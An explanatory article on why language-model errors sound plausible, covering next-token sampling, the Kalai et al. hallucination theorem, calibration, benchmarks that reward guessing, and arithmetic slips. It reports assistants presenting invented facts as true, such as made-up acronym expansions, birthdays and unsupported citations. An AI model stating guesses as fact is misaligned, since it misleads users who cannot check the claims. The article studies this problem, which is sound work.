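# Why language-model errors are plausible and hard to notice

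## How a language model writes, one token at a time

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To write, it picks one continuation according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks (mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers) that their developers have fitted to a large part of the text on the web. The prose these models produce is nearly always grammatical and on topic. Some of it is false, and the false parts tend to look like the true ones, largely because of how the models generate it. For example, a date may be off by a year, or a reference may name a real journal but an article that does not exist.

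### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more often. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a 77% probability of coming next.

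The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, where the upright bar means "given":

p(text) = p(first token) × p(second | first) × p(third | first and second) × ...

So the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, about 34%. The formula also shows that each new token depends on the model's earlier output as well as the user's words. If the model writes a wrong year near the start of a paragraph, later ages and anniversaries will tend to agree with it.

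The network itself produces a raw score for each token, known as a logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can choose. Temperature changes how far ahead the top token is, but not which token is on top. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the same four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the percentages above when τ is 1. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and lowering τ to 0.1 raises it to 95%. When τ is 10, the four words are almost equally likely, between 27% and 23%.

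A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which produces generic and repetitive text. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. Each token in the long tail of odd choices is very improbable, but there are so many that sampling occasionally picks one and ruins the sentence. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives a made-up example, "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." Operators therefore usually lower the temperature or cut off the tail. Nucleus sampling, a common way to cut it off, draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold, such as 90%.

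### An invented treaty

To see how these choices affect a fact, suppose a model has written "The treaty was signed in 18" and the next token will supply the last two digits. The correct year is 1871, and the model gives it a probability of 40%. It gives 25% to 1872, 15% to 1870, and 19.9% to twenty other years, split evenly. The remaining 0.1% goes to tokens that would not complete a year.

Plain sampling then gives a false date 60% of the time. It gives an ill-formed ending, such as "signed in 18 gravel", about once in a thousand tries. Two-thirds of the wrong answers are off by one year.

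| How the program chooses | 1871 (correct) | 1870 or 1872 | Other years | Not a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 40% | 40% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 65% | 34% | 1% | practically 0 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 90% | 44% | 44% | 12% | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual ways of cleaning up the output remove the nonsense endings entirely, but under nucleus sampling the date is still wrong 56% of the time. Greedy decoding gets the date right only because the example gives the correct year the highest probability. If the treaty were instead from 1872, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, while plain sampling would produce the right year about one time in four.

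These numbers are made up and don't represent an error rate. A current model would put nearly all of the probability on the right year for a famous treaty.

### What the probabilities measure

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through an enormous body of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the text reads "1871" and the model gave that year a probability of 40%, the penalty is 0.92; at 90%, it would be 0.11.

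That calculation does not take truth into account. If the training text contains a misprint and reads "1872", the model is penalized for failing to predict the misprint. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* notes that statements in the training text are not labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. In a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace false statements partly to this stage, and a diagram in the article labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

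A token's probability measures how well the token continues the text. It is often a good guide to the truth, because much of what people write is true and repeated. After the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because the answer appears on many pages of the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, for the same reason. Probability is a worse guide when the training text contains little about a subject. The probabilities must still add up to one, so a well-trained model spreads them over tokens of the right kind, such as years after "signed in" or surnames after a first name. Kalai and colleagues also proved that pretraining produces some false statements even when the training text contains none.

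"The treaty was signed in 1871", "Both governments signed it in 1871" and "It dates from 1871" are three strings of tokens that make the same claim, so the claim's probability is divided among them. Suppose a true claim has six wordings at 5% each, and a false one has a single wording at 8%. The true claim is more probable in total, 30% against 8%, but the most probable single string is the false one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set this difficulty aside in part of their mathematics by assuming one fixed format per fact, and remark that one may expect even more false statements with several formats.

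A model fresh from pretraining does little but continue text. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early case in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises look like that. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers post-train it. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then on problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and logic. Post-training changes the model's next-token distributions a great deal. For instance, it can make "I don't know" a probable reply to a hard question, and a model that gives this reply is said to abstain. But an assistant still writes its answer by drawing one token at a time from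 these distributions.

### Plausible errors, gross errors and calibration

A plausible falsehood that a model states as fact is usually called a hallucination. Some writers use the word more broadly; Jurafsky and Martin apply it to any factually incorrect output, with an emphasis on invented people and facts. A plausible error is a false statement that fits its context in grammar, style, type and rough magnitude, such as giving the year as 1872 when it was 1871. A gross error is a false statement that an ordinary reader can spot without looking anything up.

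The difference between an error readers can catch and one they can't can be small. The *Nature* article reports how three popular assistants answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both have the right initials, and a reader who had never seen the abbreviation couldn't reject ChatGPT's answer. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which sounds like finance but doesn't abbreviate to PGGB. Anyone who checked the letters would catch the error, but a reader in a hurry might not check.

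For most of the history of machine-generated text, readers could easily tell that it was unreliable. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, includes imitations of English built by hand. To choose each word based on the one before, Shannon opened a book at random, noted a word, turned to another page, read until that word came up again and wrote down the next word. The result begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Any four or five words in a row could pass as English, but the whole means nothing. Shannon observed that such samples hold together over about twice the range that the method takes into account. Seventy years later GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications*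 (2019), still listed failures that any reader would spot, including repeated passages, sudden changes of topic and fires burning under water. Even on subjects common in GPT-2's training text, such as Brexit, only about half of the samples were reasonable. Readers get much less warning of unreliable text from the more fluent models that came later.

Whether a model's probabilities can be trusted is a separate question, called calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on. Similarly, a model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability are true.

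A calibrated model can still be uninformative and often wrong. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a calibrated model is asked for the years of many treaties and each time assigns the probabilities in the example above, 40%, 25%, 15% and a tail. Its top year will be correct for 40% of the treaties. If the program samples, it is right only when the sampled year matches the true one, which happens just under 25% of the time: 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15², plus a little for the tail. About three dates in four are then wrong, even though the probabilities are calibrated. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that pretrained models "are calibrated and can't tell fact from fiction."

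Post-training tends to make a model less well calibrated. The clearest published evidence still comes from OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning (training by reward, part of post-training), the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate, and afterwards they matched it less well. Readers of ordinary chat output see only the text, not these probabilities, and showing people how sure a model is is a separate problem.

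### Reasoning, search and code

Models in 2026 seldom go straight from question to answer. Developers now train them to write out intermediate steps first, so the final answer depends on those steps as well as on the question. Counting letters shows how this can change the result. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and two other assistants gave answers that included 6 and 7, which are very large errors for an eight-letter word. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a sister model that reasons before answering, wrote the word out letter by letter, kept a tally and arrived at 1. The correct count is easy to predict once each letter is in the text as its own token.

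A model also searches by writing tokens. It writes a search command, an outside program runs it, and the results are added to the text on which the next tokens depend. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run from 2023 in which a model was asked what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was made for. The model searched for the remote and got the name of the program, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" failed but returned some similar titles. The model then searched for "Front Row (software)" and found the answer, the keyboard's function keys. Similarly, a model can write a short program for a computer to run, and then only has to copy the result.

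For the invented treaty, a page in the context that gives the date as 1871 might raise the probability of that year from 40% to 99%. The answer can still be wrong if the page concerns another treaty or is itself mistaken. For some questions, no page has the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays that no public source lists. Even with search, a model must guess or abstain on these.

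Nearly all of this output still comes one token at a time. One exception is Mercury 2, a commercial model that generates several tokens at once by a technique borrowed from image generators (TWIML AI, *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon*, podcast episode, 2026). Such a design is unlikely to end plausible errors by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whatever order it produces words in.

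## Why a model invents a plausible birthday

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. All three answers are real dates in the requested format, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

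The group's 2026 *Nature* article traces such answers to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining makes some of them unavoidable, even if every training text is true. Later training could remove them, but most tests that developers use to compare models score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

### Writing text and checking text

The proof relies on the fact that a model which wrote only true statements could also be used to recognize them. So if true statements about some kind of fact are hard to recognize, a model must also make errors when writing about that kind of fact.

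Kalai and colleagues turn recognition into a sorting task, the "is it valid?" problem. Take a long list of plausible texts. Half are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell them apart. A language model never takes this test, but its probabilities can do the sorting: mark a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and mark it as an error otherwise. Then, for any model,

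err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixed list that the model, used as a sorter, gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Add up the probability the model gives to all texts above the cutoff, do the same for the source of the training text, and take the difference.

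The factor of two comes from the sorter's two kinds of mistake. When it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixed list, so the model writes an accepted one more than twice as often as it appears there. The sorter may also reject valid texts. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of the training source, and therefore 15% of the mixed list. A model with δ = 0 also puts 30% of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Valid texts can take up very little of that, at most 1/|E| each or |V|/|E| in total, and the rest goes to errors.

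Birthdays are close to the worst case. Leaving out leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If some people's birthdays never appear in the training text, a model might give every date the same probability, 1/365, for each of them. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 50%. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

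### Spelling, pronouns and dates

Spelling is the opposite case because its rules hold in nearly every English text. A diagram in the *Nature* article contrasts "Greetings. How can I help?" with "Greatings. How kan eye help?" A model that has read enough text can tell which new sentences are spelled correctly. For such a model, err_iiv is close to zero, and the formula no longer implies that it must make errors. This doesn't guarantee good spelling, but large models do spell well. Birthdays follow no such rules, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict the next one.

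Readers are in the same position as the model. Anyone who knows English can spot "Greatings" without a dictionary, because they have learned the same regularities as the model, but nobody can tell by looking that August 29 should have been August 28. Pretraining therefore tends to remove the errors that readers would have caught and leave those they could catch only by finding a record of the fact. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which covers only models.

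Some errors are easy to notice because the model has failed to learn a pattern that its readers know well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It uses only the words "out of", so it can't favor "her mind" after one and "his mind" after the other. If the two openings are equally common, it gets at least half of the endings wrong. Modern models have a similar problem with counting letters, because they receive tokens instead of letters. Better designs have removed most errors of this kind, but no design can recover a date that the training text doesn't contain.

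### Facts that appear only once

How often a pretrained model invents a birthday depends on how many birthdays its training text leaves out. Nobody can count those directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates their number from the birthdays that appear exactly once in the text.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Celebrities who come up repeatedly account for 800 of these mentions, and people who come up only once, perhaps in an obituary, account for the other 200. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new as the share of one-off mentions, which is 20% here. For somebody new, the model can only guess among the possible dates, and it will almost always guess wrong. If questions follow the same distribution as the training text, a calibrated model gets about 20% of birthdays wrong.

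The exact version of the theorem subtracts three things from the 20%: a term of 2/364 (about half a percentage point), a term that shrinks as the training text grows, and δ. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the estimate is nearly the best possible. Some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20%, so calibration alone doesn't force the rate any higher. The 200 one-off birthdays only indicate how many others the text has missed. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, and it could in principle memorize them all.

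Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The newer version adds questions and the option of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues report that a 2026 experimental follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and false statements. The theory does not easily explain why models invent references, since other texts usually mention published works more than once. The *Nature* article suggests that poor models may be the cause.

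### What the proof assumes

The general formula assumes little more than an error-free training source and a clear line between valid texts and errors. The birthday theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Birthdays fit these assumptions fairly well, but birth years do not, because a good model can narrow them down from a graduation date or a war record. Real training text also contains mistakes, and real users ask about things the text rarely covers. Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase errors.

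The most important assumption is calibration, a small δ. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would lower its training penalty, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. Calibration is a weak requirement, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives all texts equal probability meets it perfectly.

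A model can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. One that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, even if its training text answered all of them. For that model, δ is 100% and the formula's lower limit falls below zero. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore true of a model fresh from pretraining, but not of an assistant. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", which makes GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training look less like a flaw. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

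An assistant needs to say "I don't know" to the right questions, and adding such replies to the pretraining text isn't enough to ensure that. The theorem already allows for any number of them, and a calibrated model reproduces them about as often as they appear in the text.

### Familiar names

Anthropic researchers have found part of the mechanism behind this in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the small assistant's internal signals as it answers questions about people. One group of signals, on by default, leads the model to say that it can't answer. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other signals that suppress this group, and the model answers. With the made-up name Michael Batkin, the default signals stay on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name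 signals for Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy had no part in writing. The finding comes from one model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and newer models may work differently.

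*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) reports a behavioral test that is consistent with this. Fan and colleagues wrote short questions about real but obscure artworks in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked the same questions about artworks and papers they had made up. The models tended to guess about the obscure items and decline to answer about the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item has left enough traces in the training text to make an answer seem possible, while a made-up item has left none. A user who tests an assistant by asking about an imaginary person may therefore trust it too much.

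In this test, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned before answering, especially on the obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

### Why guessing pays

Although assistants can learn to decline, they still guess often. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student should never leave a blank. A model graded this way should likewise never decline to answer. Developers choose training data and methods partly by the scores they produce, so this grading encourages guessing.

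In June 2025 the group reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Only WildBench, which uses a model to grade replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its grading guide gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which is the score "I don't know" would probably get. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

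An old remedy is to take off points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and a blank scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c) × L

points from giving it. This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and guessing always pays. It is 50% if an error costs one point, 75% if it costs three and 90% if it costs nine. A grader who would rather not use negative scores can give t points for a blank and none for an error, which leads to the same choices.

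The model's best year for the invented treaty had a probability of 40%, so guessing it scores 0.4 points on average if errors carry no penalty and −0.2 points if an error loses a point. A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so even a penalty of one hundredth of a point makes "I don't know" the better reply.

No single penalty for errors suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. The article therefore recommends "open rubrics", questions that state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. It also recommends that developers apply this to the main benchmarks, because those can easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

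They first show the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors are free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors are free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

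Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, even though o4-mini gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5. Once GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty, it nearly stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead. It answered an extra 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 points of accuracy. So it was probably right on about one in ten of the questions it had declined before, and most of its abstentions had been sensible.

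A larger experiment in February 2026 tested whether a benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In the table below, each arrow points from the score without the safeguard to the score with it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, told that errors are free | Net score, told that an error costs 1 |
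|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy on the ordinary benchmark, even though it cut errors a lot. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard raised every score.

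Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in the middle column come from that choice rather than from abstaining, which makes that part of the result less impressive than it looks. Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

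The experiment shows which methods a benchmark favors, but not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, because the researchers didn't train a model on open rubrics to compare with one trained the usual way. Other causes are possible, including training on human approval. Ordinary users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so even an assistant that behaves well under a stated rule usually has to judge the stakes itself.

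### What current hallucination rates count

Some benchmarks now penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for the testing company Artificial Analysis, with questions on business, health, law, software, the humanities and the sciences. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. When it came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By the fall of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original 6,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

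Artificial Analysis released a new version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which means it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

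The page also ranks models by "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread. Fable 5.2 has a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21), although only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

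Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes both figures in the company's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%. This is a step in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend, though accuracy still has more weight.

HalluHard instead tests long answers with sources, over several turns of conversation. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and another model writes two follow-ups for each. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. In law, medicine and research, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each reply and looks up the sources. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, the judge fails a whole reply if it uses any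 package or function that doesn't exist.

In February 2026, Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average error rate, 30%. Without search, its rate was 60%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a rate of 38% with search and 54% without. Within each model family, the stronger models had lower rates, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

A true statement fails the test if the cited page doesn't back it up, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The questions are deliberately hard, and the judge is imperfect. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time.

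Search helps much more with simple questions than with detailed ones. Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. That is about as high as the test allows, since roughly 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. A paper's title appears on many web pages, while its details are often only in the paper itself.

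### What to call these errors

Many writers dislike the word "hallucination" because it comes from the study of perception, and a model that invents a birthday hasn't misperceived anything. The blogger Scott Alexander calls such errors guesses, which fits Kalai and colleagues' comparison of models to exam students. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a patient reports sincerely. The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry accept none of these terms.

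Frankfurt's "bullshit" suits pretraining, where the penalty for a bad prediction doesn't depend on truth. It suits assistants less well, because GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions that it would have gotten wrong, and the four models in the open-rubric experiment generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose. "Guess" fits that behavior better, but people who guess usually know they are guessing and can say so. When Kalai and colleagues asked assistants about PGGB, the assistants presented invented meanings as the usual one. "Confabulation" is close to what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switched off the refusal and the model made up an answer. All three words describe people, though, and suggest sincerity, indifference or self-knowledge that a model may not have.

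How researchers define hallucination also changes what they count. Kalai and colleagues avoid the issue by proving their results for any set of errors. Fan and colleagues count only claims without support in the model's training or in the documents it was given. They exclude reasoning mistakes, such as a wrong sum, and mistakes that come from outdated training text.

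## Why wrong sums come out nearly right

When a language model gets a multiplication wrong, its answer often still has about the right size and last digit, because those are much easier to get than the rest. These errors have a different cause from wrong birthdays, since a product can be worked out entirely from the question, while birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn.

### One product, column by column

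Take 7,346 × 8,219, which is 60,376,774. The size is easy to estimate, since 7.3 × 8.2 is about 59.9 and the answer must therefore be near 60 million. The last digit is easy too. It comes from 6 × 9 = 54, so the answer ends in 4. The digits in between take long multiplication:

| Column | Digit products | Total with carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6×9 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 4×9 + 6×1 | 42 + 5 = 47 | 7 | 4 |
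| Hundreds | 3×9 + 4×1 + 6×2 | 43 + 4 = 47 | 7 | 4 |
| Thousands | 7×9 + 3×1 + 4×2 + 6×8 | 122 + 4 = 126 | 6 | 12 |
| Ten thousands | 7×1 + 3×2 + 4×8 | 45 + 12 = 57 | 7 | 5 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×2 + 3×8 | 38 + 5 = 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Millions | 7×8 | 56 + 4 = 60 | 60 | |

Calculating the ones digit takes one product of two digits, while the thousands digit takes four such products plus the carry from the earlier columns. The 3 in the hundred-thousands place depends on all eight digits in the question because of the carries.

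If someone carries 4 instead of 5 out of the ten-thousands column, the next column comes to 42 and the answer becomes 60,276,774. Only the hundred-thousands digit is wrong, and the error is about a sixth of 1%. A reader who checks the size and the last digit will accept it.

An old check called casting out nines catches the mistake. Repeatedly adding up a number's digits until one digit is left gives the number's remainder after division by 9 (a 9 counts as 0), because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1. The digits of 7,346 add up to 20, which reduces to 2, and so do the digits of 8,219. Their product must therefore reduce to 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of the correct product, 60,376,774, add up to 40, which reduces to 4. The digits of 60,276,774 add up to 39, which reduces to 12 and then 3, so that answer is wrong.

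Of the 100,000 eight-digit numbers that begin with 60 and end in 4, only one is right. Casting out nines rejects 88,889 of the 99,999 wrong ones. It misses any error that is a multiple of nine, including swapped digits, so 60,736,774 passes. But unlike a quick look at the answer, it gives the middle digits as much weight as the first and last ones.

### Partly correct products in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication and two other kinds of problem that take many steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

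Many of the wrong answers were partly right. To predict which parts a model would get, the researchers calculated how much the digits of the question reveal about each digit of the answer:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a digit Y in the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once some digits X of the question are known. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so the ratio is 1. The leading digits of the factors also provide a lot of information about the leading digit of the product. Knowing one pair of digits barely reduces the uncertainty of a middle digit, so its ratio is close to zero.

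The models had learned the patterns that this measure predicted, and they also correctly produced features such as the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros. These features depend on only a few digits of the question, which is why the models got them right and why readers can check them in their heads.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen, but its accuracy dropped sharply on other sizes. Training it on written-out steps didn't solve this. When the researchers checked each step, they usually found more errors carried over from earlier steps than new miscalculations. Yet in one set of four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized common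 products, so its written working did not fully explain its answers.

They also argued that long calculations were bound to fail. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of a wrong answer is about

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The product in the table takes 16 digit multiplications and 15 additions. With a 1% chance of error at each of these 31 steps, the answer is wrong about 27% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it is wrong 0.3% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but it rests on the assumption that recovery from a mistake is rare. Current models make far fewer mistakes per step and can go back and correct them, so the calculation is weak evidence about them.

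### Rules of thumb inside the model

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four openly available models that produce answers to arithmetic problems. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer, 158, is a single token. To find these parts, they replaced a component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, the main model in the study, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (the network's individual units), or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for arithmetic.

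Most of these neurons implement a simple rule. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the question falls within some range. An automatic procedure classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as implementing rules of thumb like these. Each neuron whose rule matches the problem adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the most probable token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a proper algorithm and with memorized answers.

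They located these parts using only problems that the model had solved, so the experiment mainly explains correct answers, but it also suggests how nearly correct ones could arise. Suppose some rules favor numbers from 150 to 180 and others favor numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. If the rules that should separate these three are weak, the model may write 168, which again has a reasonable size and the right last digit.

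### Near in digits or near in value

Levy and Geva (2024) report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that errors like 168 for 158 are common. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and it often wasn't the last one. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

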